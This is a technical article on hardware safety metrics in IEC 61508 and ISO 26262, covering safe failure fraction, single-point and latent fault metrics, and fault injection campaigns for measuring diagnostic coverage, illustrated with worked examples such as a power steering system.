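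A more interesting defence is that needless trips can expose dangerous failures. When a valve closes for no reason, the crew that comes to restore it may find a failure that would otherwise have stayed hidden until the next proof test. A master's thesis at NTNU, *Effect of Safe Failures on the Reliability of Safety Instrumented Systems* (2008), examined this for a shutdown valve that protects against overpressure. It used a Markov model, which represents the valve as in one of several states (working, closed needlessly, failed without anyone knowing) and assigns a rate to each move between them. These rates determine the share of time the valve spends in each state.

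Time spent with a dangerous undetected failure contributed most to PFD. The time needed to restore the valve after a needless closure had no significant effect. Needless closures revealed hidden failures, assuming the crew finds and repairs everything that is wrong. But the benefit was significant only when the dangerous failure rate was high, and SFF had to be close to 100% to make a significant difference to PFD. The thesis concludes that safe failures do not justify less redundancy but are a reason to allow longer intervals between proof tests.

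A rough calculation shows why the benefit is so small. Without needless trips, a hidden failure lasts on average for half the test interval τ. If needless trips occur at a low rate λS and each one exposes any hidden failure, they shorten this time by a fraction of about λSτ/3. For the extra 500 FIT and yearly tests, the reduction is 0.15%. To cut the PFD by 9%, the device would have to trip needlessly about once every three years, or some 34,000 FIT. Its SFF would then be 99.7%, which agrees with the thesis's finding that only values near 100% matter.

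Needless trips also do harm through lost production, the risks of a restart and, as Hauge and colleagues mention, emissions from burning off gas. In *Safety Achieved by the Safe Failure Fraction (SFF) in IEC 61508*, Yoshimura and Sato (2008) modelled how the SFF constraints change the rate of hazardous events, choosing the kinds of system where SFF has the greatest effect. They found that the constraints improved safety only negligibly in some cases and reduced it by more than a negligible amount in others. They recommended putting the constraints on hold.

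### The diagnostic failure fraction

In their 2006 paper, Lundteigen and Rausand proposed a replacement that gives no credit for safe failures. The diagnostic failure fraction is

DFF = λDD / (λS + λDD + λDU)

For the device above, DFF is 300/500, or 60%. After the manufacturer fits the cheaper power supply, DFF falls to 300/1,000, or 30%, while SFF rises from 80% to 90%. Lundteigen and Rausand think it may be right to penalise safe failures in this way, because needless trips wear out equipment, create restoration work and teach staff to distrust alarms. They add that the table would need new thresholds, since DFF is lower than SFF, and that more research is needed to find out whether the change is worth making.

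DFF's own weakness is that it ignores fail-safe design. Suppose the designer adds a spring that makes 80 of the original device's 100 FIT of dangerous undetected failures safe. The rates are now 180 FIT safe, 300 FIT dangerous detected and 20 FIT dangerous undetected. Dangerous undetected failures are one-fifth as frequent as before, and SFF rises from 80% to 96%, but DFF is still 60%. Analog Devices similarly complains that ISO 13849, a machinery standard that uses diagnostic coverage where IEC 61508 uses SFF, gives designers no credit for failures that end safely.

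### A reliable device without diagnostics

Analog Devices compares two designs that have the same rate of dangerous undetected failures. One uses expensive, highly reliable components with a dangerous failure rate of 50 FIT and has no diagnostics. The other uses cheap components with a dangerous failure rate of 5,000 FIT, but its diagnostics detect 99% of those failures, leaving 50 FIT undetected. Both designs have a PFH of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is inside the SIL 3 band.

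If all these failures are dangerous, the reliable design has an SFF of 0% and the cheap one 99%. If both are type B devices, the cheap design can be used alone at SIL 3, but the reliable one cannot be used alone at any level. Three copies of the reliable design, any one of which could perform the safety function, would reach only SIL 2. DFF does not help, because it also gives 0% and 99%.

The Analog Devices engineer asked LinkedIn users whether they would prefer an inherently reliable system or one that needs diagnostics to be equally reliable. The 58 votes split evenly. Members of the IEC working group responsible for the standard cast ten of them, and seven of those ten were for the inherently reliable system, which has an SFF of zero. A small online poll is weak evidence of what engineers in general think, but this one shows that people who work on the standard disagree about whether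 its metric favors the right systems.

Some of those who preferred diagnostics seemed to assume that the real failure rate, including design errors, would be lower in the system that checks itself. This is the best argument for SFF, but whether it holds depends on which estimate is wrong. If all the failure rates are ten times too low, both designs have 500 FIT of undetected dangerous failures, and diagnostics give no advantage. If instead conditions in the plant cause another 500 FIT of dangerous failures that nobody foresaw, the reliable design has 550 FIT undetected, while the design with diagnostics has 300 if it catches even half of the unforeseen failures.

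The cheap design, however, depends on a second estimate, its diagnostic coverage, and SFF is calculated with no allowance for error in that estimate. If the diagnostics detect 95% of failures and not 99%, the undetected rate is 250 FIT, five times the stated figure. The reliable design doesn't depend on a coverage estimate, which gives a buyer reason to prefer it if they doubt the coverage claim more than they fear unforeseen failures. Otherwise they have reason to prefer the cheap design.

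Detected failures also create work. A plant with 100 of the cheap devices, at 4,950 FIT each, would have about four detected dangerous failures a year, and staff would have to respond to each one promptly. With 100 of the reliable devices, the plant would have a dangerous failure of any kind about once in 23 years. Diagnostics also add circuitry and software that can themselves contain faults. Analog Devices asks whether any real evidence shows that their benefit outweighs the added complexity, and does not cite any.

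Standards for other fields differ in the diagnostic coverage they require. ISO 13849 uses the same thresholds of 60%, 90% and 99%, with the stated aim of avoiding too much emphasis on raw reliability. The IEC 61496 series, for light curtains and laser scanners that guard machines, in effect requires 100% coverage from a single-channel device. The avionics hardware standard DO-254 has no diagnostic requirement, as far as the engineer knows. Despite these doubts, the engineer concedes that SFF may be a good compromise, because it is hard to write simple rules that cover every case.

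### A single part that dominates the ratio

Like the temperature probe described earlier, computer memory can fail often and be easy to check, which can hide poor diagnostics elsewhere in a device. Analog Devices gives the example of a microcontroller with one megabit of memory and a soft error rate of 1,000 FIT. A soft error flips a stored bit without damaging the chip, and can be caused by radiation, for example. Error-correcting codes store extra bits with each word of data, which the hardware can use to find and repair a flipped bit, and a designer can easily claim 99% coverage for them.

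Suppose that all the memory errors are dangerous and that the rest of the microcontroller adds 70 FIT of dangerous failures with no diagnostics. The codes catch 990 of 1,070 FIT, so the SFF is 92.5% and the device can be used alone at SIL 2. A better memory might have only 100 FIT of soft errors. The codes would then catch 99 of 170 FIT, and the SFF would drop to 58%. The undetected dangerous rate would fall from 80 FIT to 71, yet the standard would no longer allow the device to be used alone. Since the example has no safe failures, DFF gives the same percentages.

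Relying on the memory in this way also complies with the standard. An assessor who reads the whole FMEDA will see the 70 FIT without diagnostics, but a customer who sees only the SFF on a certificate will not. A separate minimum for each major part would address this, but it would require more diagnostics for parts that hardly ever fail. The Analog Devices engineer is not sure this would be an improvement, and suggests in a later post that adding diagnostics only for the most significant failure modes might be perfectly acceptable.

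### Whether a second device is the right remedy

Under Route 1H, a designer must add redundancy when a device's SFF is too low. How much this helps depends on how independently the devices fail. The probability that two independent sensors have both failed by time t is about (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over a test interval τ. For the sensor with 30 FIT of dangerous undetected failures and yearly tests, that is about 2 in 100 million. But if 10% of the failures come from a cause that disables both sensors at once, such as a blocked pipe they share, the pair has a PFD of about 0.000013, almost all of it from shared causes. The second sensor then improves the PFD by a factor of ten, compared with several thousand if the failures were independent.

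Analog Devices points out that a type B device needs an SFF of 99% to be used alone at SIL 3, but only 90% if the designer installs two, even though identical devices share design errors and one error could defeat both. The rule for combining different devices is also lenient. The limit for parallel channels is the best channel's SIL plus the HFT, so in one of Lundteigen's examples, three channels that individually reach SIL 1, SIL 1 and SIL 2 are together permitted SIL 4.

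Using examples from offshore oil and gas, Lundteigen and Rausand (2009) conclude in *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508* that architectural constraints may be necessary to compensate for systematic failures, but that SFF should not determine them. They consider SFF "an unnecessary concept". In the same year, defending her doctoral thesis, *Safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, Lundteigen also argued that added redundancy may not have the intended effect. Two sensors of different designs would seem to compensate for systematic failures better than two identical ones, whatever their SFF.

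A redundancy rule can work without SFF. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, set the redundancy of sensors and valves this way. According to Lundteigen and Rausand's description of its table, SIL 1 required one device, SIL 2 two and SIL 3 three, with one fewer needed under certain conditions. Such a rule gives manufacturers no reason to add safe failures, but it doesn't reward better diagnostics either. In their lecture slides, Lundteigen and Rausand ask what the thresholds in IEC 61508 are based on and whether such prescriptive rules might be a false comfort. They still consider architectural constraints a useful way to preserve good practice.

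The third edition of IEC 61508 looks likely to keep using SFF to limit the permitted SIL. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 2 keeps the tables of maximum SIL for type A and type B devices, and IEC's latest list of significant changes does not mention removing them.

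## How ISO 26262 counts single-point and latent faults

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, uses two metrics instead of SFF. The single-point fault metric (SPFM) concerns faults that can cause a hazard alone. The latent fault metric (LFM) concerns faults that stay hidden until another fault makes them dangerous. The standard also limits the absolute rate of hazardous failures.

The analysis starts from a safety goal, a requirement on the whole vehicle such as "the power steering must not turn the wheels by itself". Each safety goal has an ASIL, which depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well a typical driver could avoid harm. Steering and braking systems need ASIL D, the most stringent level, according to Verification Academy's *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs*.

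### Fault classes in a power steering system

In a hypothetical power steering system, a sensor measures how hard the driver turns the steering wheel, and a main processor calculates how much the motor should help. A second processor repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the second processor turns on a warning light and opens a switch that cuts power to the motor. An unpowered motor is the safe state because the driver can still steer, though with more effort.

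The table applies the fault classes that Bağbaba (2022), in *Methods to Optimize Functional Safety Assessment for Automotive Integrated Circuits*, describes.

| Class | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The motor's power supply fails | The motor stops and cannot turn the wheels |
| Single-point | The sensor signals a turn that the driver isn't making, and nothing checks the sensor | The motor turns the wheels |
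| Residual | The main processor makes an error that the second processor misses | The motor turns the wheels |
| Multiple-point, detected | The main processor makes an error that the second processor catches | The motor stops and the warning light comes on |
| Multiple-point, perceived | A worn switch makes the motor's help come and go, and may not open when needed | The driver notices that something is wrong |
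| Multiple-point, latent | The switch sticks in the closed position | The steering feels normal, but nothing can cut the power |

Single-point and residual faults both lead directly to the hazard. A single-point fault is in a part that has no safety mechanism, while a residual fault is in a part whose safety mechanism fails to catch it. A detected error in the main processor counts as a multiple-point fault because the wheels would turn only if the second processor or the switch had also failed.

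The perceived class gives credit for a driver noticing a problem, much as the Norwegian PDS method does for control-room staff. This assumes the driver then has the car repaired, but a driver who gets used to odd steering may not.

As in IEC 61508, the class of a fault depends on what the system is for. The failed power supply is safe if the goal is to prevent unwanted steering, but perhaps not if the goal is to prevent a sudden loss of motor assistance in a bend. The same hardware can therefore have a different SPFM for each safety goal.

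### Why a dead safety mechanism is a latent fault

The stuck switch has no effect on the steering unless the main processor later makes an error, so the car may drive normally for years. The vocabulary in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) calls the combined failure a dual-point failure, a term that includes cases where one fault affects a safety-related part and the other affects the safety mechanism meant to protect it.

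Designers deal with latent faults by testing the safety mechanism itself. Verification Academy gives the example of a voltage regulator that must supply between 4.5 and 5.5 volts. Two comparators check the voltage continuously, but they can fail too, so designers usually add a built-in self-test. In the steering system, the second processor could open the switch each time the driver starts the car and confirm that the motor loses power.

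Some faults in a safety mechanism can cause a hazard directly, so they are not latent. In *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, Grosse, Hampton and colleagues separate the active part of a mechanism from the passive part. Their example is a memory buffer with error-correcting codes. All data leaving the buffer passes through a decoder that repairs flipped bits, so a fault in the decoder's active part can corrupt good data. The passive part only reports errors, and a fault there is harmless until another one occurs. Of the decoder's 1,040 possible faults, 986 were in the active part. An analyst who treated them all as latent would overestimate the SPFM.

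When a mechanism corrects errors without reporting them, its own faults can also go unnoticed. Grosse and colleagues analysed a second decoder, from a general-purpose microcontroller, which has separate signals for single-bit errors (which it can correct) and double-bit errors (which it can only detect). With only the double-bit signal connected, coverage of latent faults was 15.7% in the active part and 40% in the passive part. With both signals connected, the figures were 47.7% and 89.5%. The circuit was the same in both cases, so a chip maker cannot state the coverage without knowing which signals the customer will use.

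### The two formulas

The metrics appear in an annex to Part 5 of the standard that is mandatory for anyone who claims to comply. Bağbaba gives them as

SPFM = 1 − Σ(λSPF + λRF) / Σλ

LFM = 1 − ΣλMPF,latent / Σ(λ − λSPF − λRF)

Here λSPF, λRF and λMPF,latent are the failure rates for single-point, residual and latent multiple-point faults. λ is the total failure rate, including safe faults, and the sums run over all safety-related hardware. SPFM is the share of the total rate that comes from faults that cannot cause the hazard alone. LFM is the proportion of that share that comes from faults that are not latent.

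Suppose the steering hardware has a total failure rate of 1,000 FIT. Of this, 600 FIT are faults in the main function that could turn the wheels, and the safety mechanism covers 99% of them. Another 300 FIT are safe. The last 100 FIT are in the safety mechanism, all in its passive part, and the start-up test finds 90% of them. The main function then has 6 FIT of residual faults, and the safety mechanism has 10 FIT of latent ones:

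SPFM = 1 − 6/1,000 = 99.4%

LFM = 1 − 10/994 ≈ 99.0%

Safe faults raise both figures. Without the 300 safe FIT, the SPFM would be 1 − 6/700, or 99.1%, which is still above the 99% target for ASIL D. But if the mechanism covered only 98.5% of the main function's faults, the SPFM would be 99.1% with the safe faults and 98.7% without them, so the design would meet the target only because safe faults are counted.

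The active part of the mechanism has a larger effect. If faults making up 20 of its 100 FIT could turn the wheels directly and nothing else caught them, the SPFM would fall from 99.4% to 97.4%.

Some web pages misstate the LFM formula. The engineering blog Systems Synapse subtracts safe faults in the denominator instead of single-point and residual faults. The error is small in the steering example, where the blog's version gives 98.6%, but it would matter if the start-up test found only 20% of the mechanism's faults, leaving 80 FIT latent. The correct LFM would then be 92%, which meets the ASIL D target of 90%, but the blog's formula would give 88.6%, and the designer might add a test that the standard does not require.

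The example also shows how lenient the LFM can be, since a start-up test with 20% coverage is enough for ASIL D. Without a start-up test, the steering system would have an LFM of 89.9%, just short of the target. The denominator includes every safe fault and every detected fault in the main function, so a safety mechanism that makes up a small part of the hardware can go almost untested.

### Targets and the absolute limit

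The third figure is the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), an estimate of how often random hardware failures will violate the safety goal. Bağbaba lists these targets:

| Metric | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPFM | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| LFM | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| PMHF | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

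ASIL A has no target for SPFM or LFM. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, adds that manufacturers have to calculate the PMHF for systems rated ASIL C or D, unless they use an alternative method. The ASIL D limit of 10 FIT equals 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4 in IEC 61508, but neither standard provides an official conversion between the two scales.

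The steering system has 6 FIT of residual faults, so it is within the ASIL D limit. Sources differ on whether latent faults also count towards the limit. Verification Academy describes the PMHF as a target for single-point and residual faults, while Cha, Garg and colleagues include latent faults in *Complex Safety Mechanisms Require Interoperability and Automation For Validation And Metric Closure*. Including them makes almost no difference here. If the car runs for 10,000 hours in its lifetime, 10 FIT of latent faults mean the mechanism is in a failed state for 0.005% of that time on average. Multiplying this by the 594 FIT of faults that the mechanism would otherwise catch gives 0.03 FIT. Without the start-up test, the result is still only 0.3 FIT.

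So if the failure rates are right, latent faults add very little to the danger in this example, and the LFM target is hard to justify by the calculated risk alone. A better justification is that the failure rates may be wrong, which is also the reason engineers give for the architectural constraints in IEC 61508. Latent faults also matter more in vehicles that run for longer, such as taxis and trucks.

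The absolute limit is necessary because SPFM and LFM, like SFF, would not change if every failure rate were ten times higher. The steering system's residual faults would then total 60 FIT, six times the ASIL D limit.

As with SFF, a large memory with good protection can also raise the ratios while the hardware becomes more dangerous. Grosse and colleagues compared two versions of their memory buffer:

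| | 16 entries | 1,024 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Possible faults in protected memory | 9,752 | 613,054 |
| Possible faults in unprotected control logic | 658 | 17,466 |
| SPFM | 90.60% | 97.17% |
| LFM | 76.62% | 87.45% |

The small buffer meets the SPFM and LFM targets for ASIL B, and the large one meets those for ASIL C. But the large buffer has about 27 times as many possible faults in its unprotected control logic. If those faults are about equally likely, its rate of single-point faults is higher by nearly the same factor, and only the PMHF would show the difference.

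The small buffer's SPFM also depended on how detailed the analysis was. Grosse and colleagues first assumed that every fault in the decoder's active part could violate the safety goal and that nothing would catch it, which gave an SPFM of 85.35%, too low for ASIL B. A detailed analysis, using software that some of them sell, found that only about half of those faults could violate the safety goal and that the safety mechanism covered 37.4% of that half. This raised the SPFM to 90.60% with no change to the hardware. Cautious first estimates are good practice, but they give designers under pressure a reason to refine only the assumptions that lower the SPFM.

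Infineon, a chip maker, describes the PMHF as one of two permitted methods. In the other, analysts assess each cause of a safety goal violation separately instead of adding the causes up. This should make a poorly protected part harder to overlook alongside a large, well-protected memory.

### The current edition and its revision

These targets come from the second edition of ISO 26262, which ISO published in December 2018 and still lists as current. That edition updated the first edition's target values. ISO marked Part 5 for revision in July 2024, and the comment period for a second working draft closed in March 2026. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft international standard on 14 October 2026, so voting should end in early January 2027. Approval requires at least 75% of the votes cast by national standards bodies.

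In January 2024, UL Solutions expected the third edition to be published in 2027 (*What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*, 2024). In July 2026, Omnex predicted the second quarter of 2028 (*Automotive Standards Update*, 2026). Omnex also expected the ballot draft in late 2027, but ISO released it about a year earlier, so publication before Omnex's date seems plausible. The draft's scope still includes evaluating the hardware architectural metrics, so SPFM and LFM will probably stay, though their targets may change again.

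### The time limit for handling a fault

As in IEC 61508, a safety mechanism counts only if it acts in time. ISO 26262 calls the available time the fault tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) cites the standard's definition of this interval as the minimum time between a fault and a possible hazardous event. Detecting the fault and reacting to it must together take less time than this.

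Suppose a wrong motor command could push the car out of its lane within 100 milliseconds. The second processor compares results every 20 milliseconds and cuts the power only after three disagreements in a row, so that brief electrical interference doesn't shut down the steering. Detecting a fault can therefore take up to 60 milliseconds. If the switch takes 20 milliseconds to open, the system handles the fault within 80 milliseconds, which is fast enough.

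If the designer raises the count to five disagreements to reduce needless shutdowns, detection takes up to 100 milliseconds and the whole response up to 120. The second processor still detects 99% of the faults, but may do so too late. A cautious analyst would then class all 600 FIT in the main function as able to cause the hazard, and the SPFM would fall from 99.4% to 40%.

Latent faults have a separate, longer time limit because they cause no harm until a second fault occurs. A test at each start-up can be enough for the stuck switch, but not for an error in the main processor.

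Sometimes a system cannot reach a safe state in time. Cutting power to the steering motor is acceptable when a driver can take over the steering, but a car that drives itself needs something else to steer it to a stop. For these cases, ISO 26262 defines emergency operation, a temporary mode that keeps the vehicle safe until it reaches a safe state. Designers must specify how long the vehicle can remain in this mode without unreasonable risk.

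It is difficult to decide how much time there is. According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), the standard requires engineers to identify this interval and divide it up, but gives very little guidance on how. Jones and colleagues add that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins.

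One proposal is to score the danger of a collision from 0 to 100, using factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. Engineers introduce a fault, measure how long the score takes to pass a threshold, and use the shortest time they find for each hazard. This makes the measurement repeatable, but someone still has to choose the threshold, and the shortest time found depends on which driving situations the engineers tried.

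### How the metrics differ from SFF

SPFM is closely related to SFF. *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* points out that SPFM can be rewritten as the sum of safe and multiple-point faults divided by the total. This resembles the SFF formula, except that all multiple-point faults count as favourable. These include latent faults, which is probably why the standard has a second metric for them.

The second metric avoids a dispute that IEC 61508 leaves open about how to classify failures of the diagnostics. For the steering hardware without its start-up test, the SFF is 894/900, or 99.3%, if the analyst treats the 100 FIT in the safety mechanism as having no effect, and 894/1,000, or 89.4%, if the analyst treats them as dangerous and undetected. For a type B device used alone, the first figure would permit SIL 3 and the second only SIL 1. Under ISO 26262, the SPFM is 99.4% and the LFM is 89.9%, so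 a reader can see that the main function is well protected but the safety mechanism is untested.

SFF leaves out failures that have no effect on the safety function, whereas ISO 26262 counts any fault that does not violate the safety goal as safe. SPFM and LFM therefore include harmless faults in safety-related parts. Cha and colleagues, for example, counted faults in unused logic on a car chip as safe. Adding faults that have no effect can therefore raise SPFM more easily than SFF. A manufacturer could still raise either ratio by adding faults that shut the system down needlessly, but these do not lower the PMHF, so they cannot bring a design within the absolute limit.

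ISO 26262 also defines diagnostic coverage slightly differently, as the percentage of a failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control, so an error that the memory corrects counts as covered. Analysts can assess coverage separately for residual and latent faults, as with the 99% and 90% in the steering example.

In ISO 26262, redundancy affects the metrics directly, whereas IEC 61508 has a table that permits a lower SFF in exchange for redundancy. If a car has two independent brake circuits and either can stop it safely, the loss of one circuit is a multiple-point fault, so the SPFM is higher than it would be with one circuit. But if nothing reveals the loss, the fault is latent and lowers the LFM, so both circuits still need to be checked.

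This credit for redundancy assumes that the two faults are independent. ISO's vocabulary gives the example of two microcontrollers that share a 3.3-volt supply, so one overvoltage can damage both. An analyst who examined each microcontroller separately would miss this shared cause. Bağbaba explains that engineers look for such causes in a separate dependent failure analysis, which is qualitative and does not produce a percentage.

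## How a fault injection experiment measures coverage

In the power steering example, the second processor is assumed to catch 99% of the faults in the main function. Most coverage values are assumptions when an analyst first fills in an FMEDA. Engineers check such values by fault injection, either on the system or on a simulation of it.

### What the standards ask for

Under the final draft of Part 2 of IEC 61508's first edition (IEC, 1999), analysts first calculate DC and SFF from an analysis of failure modes and their effects. Fault injection, which the draft calls "fault insertion testing", appears in a different annex, among the techniques for validating a system. The test is mandatory at every SIL if the required coverage is 90% or more, and engineers must then insert faults into individual components. Below 90%, the test is only recommended, and the designer may choose another, such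 as black-box testing.

*Accelerating Transient Fault Injection Campaigns by using Dynamic HDL Slicing* (Bagbaba, Jenihhin and colleagues, 2019) states that ISO 26262 highly recommends fault injection during the development of integrated circuits. Bagbaba explains that engineers can calculate the coverage of a standard mechanism such as an error-correcting code, although a value that is accurate for the memory cells may be wrong for the decoder in front of them. They cannot calculate it for a custom mechanism, such as a library of test programs that a processor runs on itself, so they have to measure it.

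Fault injection therefore mostly verifies coverage that the FMEDA already assumes. According to *RESCUE* (Jenihhin, Hamdioui and colleagues, 2019), engineers usually estimate early in the design how the system will behave with faults, then check those estimates later with a campaign, typically of hundreds of thousands of simulations.

### Running a campaign

To measure how many of the main processor's faults the second processor catches, the designer of the steering system would first choose a fault model, a simplified fault that a tool can apply automatically. A stuck-at fault permanently holds a signal at 0 or 1, as a broken connection might. A bit flip imitates a soft error by inverting a stored value until the program overwrites it. Sensor readings can also stick, and *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) notes that ISO 26262 lists this as a sensor failure mode.

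Next, the designer lists the places and times at which a fault could occur. According to SemiWiki, a trade website, a two-input logic gate has three places for a fault and a modern chip has over a million gates. Since each place can be stuck at 0 or at 1, such a chip has at least six million stuck-at faults. Bit flips are even more numerous because their timing matters. If 10,000 stored bits can each flip in any of a million clock cycles, there are 10 billion possible flips. Engineers usually inject a random sample of these faults, so the measured coverage has a sampling error.

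The designer also has to choose a workload, meaning the program the system runs during the test and the inputs it receives. The workload matters because a fault in a multiplier, for example, has no effect if the program never multiplies. Bagbaba and colleagues flipped bits in the register that holds an instruction's destination on a 16-bit microcontroller. The flips reached the output in 67% of runs with one program, 56% with a second and 49% with a third. For the register that holds an instruction's source, the order was reversed, at 20%, 35% and 45%.

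Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, recommend drawing both the faults and the workload at random from those expected in operation, to keep bias low. For a system that acts only in emergencies, the workload has to include emergencies. University of Virginia engineers working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission included them by simulating a nuclear plant (*Development of a Fault Injection-Based Dependability Assessment Methodology for Digital I&C Systems*, 2012). The simulation supplied two commercial reactor protection systems with realistic sensor readings, including those from turbine trips and large breaks in the cooling circuit. The regulator wanted coverage values for its risk models, which did not yet include digital control systems.

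Some workloads reveal more faults but resemble real use less. Bağbaba replaced the ordinary test inputs of an audio controller with the kind of patterns chip makers use to find manufacturing defects. The share of faults that reached an output rose from 71.5% to 99.8%. Such patterns help identify which faults could matter, but they do not show how often those faults would matter on the road.

The designer first runs the workload without faults and records the results as a reference. In *Trikarenos* (2024), a paper describing a fault-tolerant chip, scripts run the simulation once, save a checkpoint when the start-up phase ends, and store the final contents of every register. They then return to the checkpoint, flip one randomly chosen bit at a random moment, let the program finish, and compare the result with the reference. The scripts repeat this with new random choices, injecting only one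 fault per run so that the cause of any wrong result is clear.

During each run, the tool watches the outputs where a failure would show, which here means the command to the motor. It also watches the alarm signals, in this case the one that the second processor sends when the two results differ. Because an alarm has to come in time to count, Arlat and colleagues define coverage as a function of time,

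C(t) = N(t) / n

where n is the number of runs and N(t) is the number in which the mechanism has responded within time t of the fault. The function rises and then levels off, usually below 1 because some faults are never caught. The steering system has 100 milliseconds to handle a fault and its switch needs 20 of them to open, so the relevant value is C(80 ms).

### Four outcomes

At the end of each run, the tool checks whether the motor command was wrong and whether an alarm sounded in time. The table shows invented results for 10,000 faults in the main processor.

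| Motor command | Alarm in time | Runs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | 4,000 | The fault had no effect, or is still hidden |
| Correct | Yes | 600 | The motor stops needlessly |
| Wrong | Yes | 5,346 | Dangerous, detected |
| Wrong | No | 54 | Dangerous, undetected |

Coverage is calculated only from the runs with a wrong command, which gives 5,346/5,400, or 99%. SFF also counts the 600 needless stops as safe failures, which gives 5,946/6,000, or 99.1%. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 excludes the 4,000 faults with no effect from both ratios. These figures treat all injected faults as equally likely, whereas an FMEDA weights faults by failure rate.

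Other calculations give different results. Dividing the 5,946 alarms by all 10,000 faults gives 59%, which makes a good mechanism look poor, because 4,000 of the faults had no effect for it to detect. Counting every run except the 54 undetected failures as a success gives 99.5%. This figure would be even higher if the processor were idle for most of the test, because more faults would have no effect.

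The word "detected" can also mislead. In the simulation tools that Bağbaba describes, a fault counts as detected if it changes a watched output, even if it triggers no alarm. The 67% "fault coverage" that Bağbaba and colleagues report for the microcontroller therefore means that 67% of the faults reached the output. A high value shows only that the circuit is sensitive to faults, so this figure is not diagnostic coverage.

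Two of the four classes need further judgement. Some wrong commands are harmless, such as one that gives the driver no assistance, and strictly these are safe failures, but a tool that only compares outputs with the reference will class them as dangerous. When there is no alarm and the command is correct, some faults may still have left wrong values in registers that the program has not yet used. *Trikarenos* counts these separately as latent errors, which it finds by comparing the final register contents with the stored ones. Arlat and colleagues mention the more cautious option of assuming that every undetected error that seemed harmless would eventually have caused a failure.

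### Why the result says nothing about normal performance

Coverage describes only what happens after a fault. The fault-free run has to be correct before the campaign starts, because the tool compares every other run with it. If a programmer had confused left and right in the steering calculation, the reference run would steer the wrong way, and the tool would classify every run that matched it as correct. The campaign also does not measure how smoothly the motor assists the driver, so a steering system that drivers dislike can still have 99% coverage. It does not show how often faults occur either, because the engineers cause them all.

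A campaign can, however, expose design errors in the safety mechanism. If the second processor misses a whole group of faults because someone connected the comparison wrongly, the designer can fix the connection and rerun the campaign. Arlat and colleagues treat finding such errors as a separate purpose of fault injection from measuring coverage.

### Hardware, simulation and software

Engineers can inject faults into a physical device, a simulation of its circuit, or the software that runs on it. The table comes mainly from Bağbaba's comparison.

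| Method | How engineers inject a fault | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical hardware | Force voltages on a chip's pins, or expose it to radiation | Tests the real device | Added equipment can disturb the device; most internal signals are out of reach |
| Gate-level simulation | Change a signal in a model of every logic gate | Reaches every gate | Very slow |
| Register-level simulation | Flip a bit in a model of the registers and the operations between them | Faster, and possible earlier in the design | Leaves out individual gates |
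| Software | Alter the program or its data | Needs no extra hardware | Cannot reach parts that software cannot access; permanent faults are hard to imitate |

A fifth option is to load the circuit into a reprogrammable chip, which runs it much faster than a simulator can.

The choice between gate-level and register-level simulation is mostly a trade-off between detail and speed. *Towards Fault Simulation at Mixed Register-Transfer/Gate-Level Models* proposes a compromise in which only the parts that will receive faults are modelled at gate level. On several processor subsystems for vehicle chips, this was faster than a full gate-level simulation and just as accurate.

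Software injection is convenient for checking that a particular reaction works. A presentation at Automotive SPIN (2021), an Italian automotive software forum, describes a test on a vehicle's control unit. A counter goes up each time the unit executes a certain function, and a supervising program checks the counter periodically. The engineers bypassed the counter so that it stopped. As they expected, the unit reset itself and stopped sending its output to the rest of the vehicle. This confirms that the supervision works for one fault, but measuring coverage requires injecting many faults.

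### Leaving out faults that cannot matter

Harmless faults take up a disproportionate amount of computing time because the simulator can stop a run once a fault reaches the output, but otherwise has to continue to the end of the workload. Engineers therefore try to remove harmless faults from the list beforehand, which they call pruning.

Simple logic can reduce the number of runs. An AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, so an input stuck at 0 has the same effect as the output stuck at 0, and one run is enough for both. A fault is harmless and needs no run if no path connects it to the watched outputs, or if it holds a wire at 0 that is always 0 anyway.

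Formal analysis uses mathematical proof to cover every possible input, whereas a simulation run tests only one sequence of inputs. Formal analysis is slow and leaves some faults unclassified, so engineers often apply it only to the faults that simulation could not classify. In Bağbaba's audio controller, which had 57,226 possible faults, formal analysis proved that 49 faults with no effect in the simulation were safe. It also found 23 that would have reached an output with some other input, so a fault that has no effect in a simulation is not necessarily safe.

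Bagbaba and colleagues prune the fault list by time as well as by place. Their method works out in which clock cycles the circuit uses a register's contents, and injects faults only then. On the microcontroller, this removed between 1.4% and 9.9% of the injections without changing the number of faults that reached the output. *Efficient Fault Injection based on Dynamic HDL Slicing Technique* (Bagbaba, Jenihhin and colleagues, 2019) applied an earlier version to the memory of a small communications circuit. That version cut the list from 210,080 faults to 960 and the computing time from 171.5 seconds to 15.2. But the number of faults that reached the output also fell, from 1,696 to 609, so it had removed some faults that were not harmless. The later paper describes the earlier version as less accurate.

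Pruning harmless faults changes any ratio that has all injected faults in the denominator, but it does not change diagnostic coverage if the analyst counts only runs with a wrong output. In the microcontroller campaign, pruning raised the "fault coverage" of the destination register from 67% to 74% with one program, although the circuit was the same.

If engineers prune too few faults, they may treat many harmless ones as dangerous. Among the faults that a simulation based on the circuit's structure flagged in *SafeGen* (2026), 34,351 stuck-at faults and 3,894 faults in which two wires touch caused no system error when the circuit did its normal work. Some of these might still matter under a different workload, so the counts are best read as upper limits on how many harmless faults the structural method wrongly flagged.

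### Pin-level injection in the Delta-4 network

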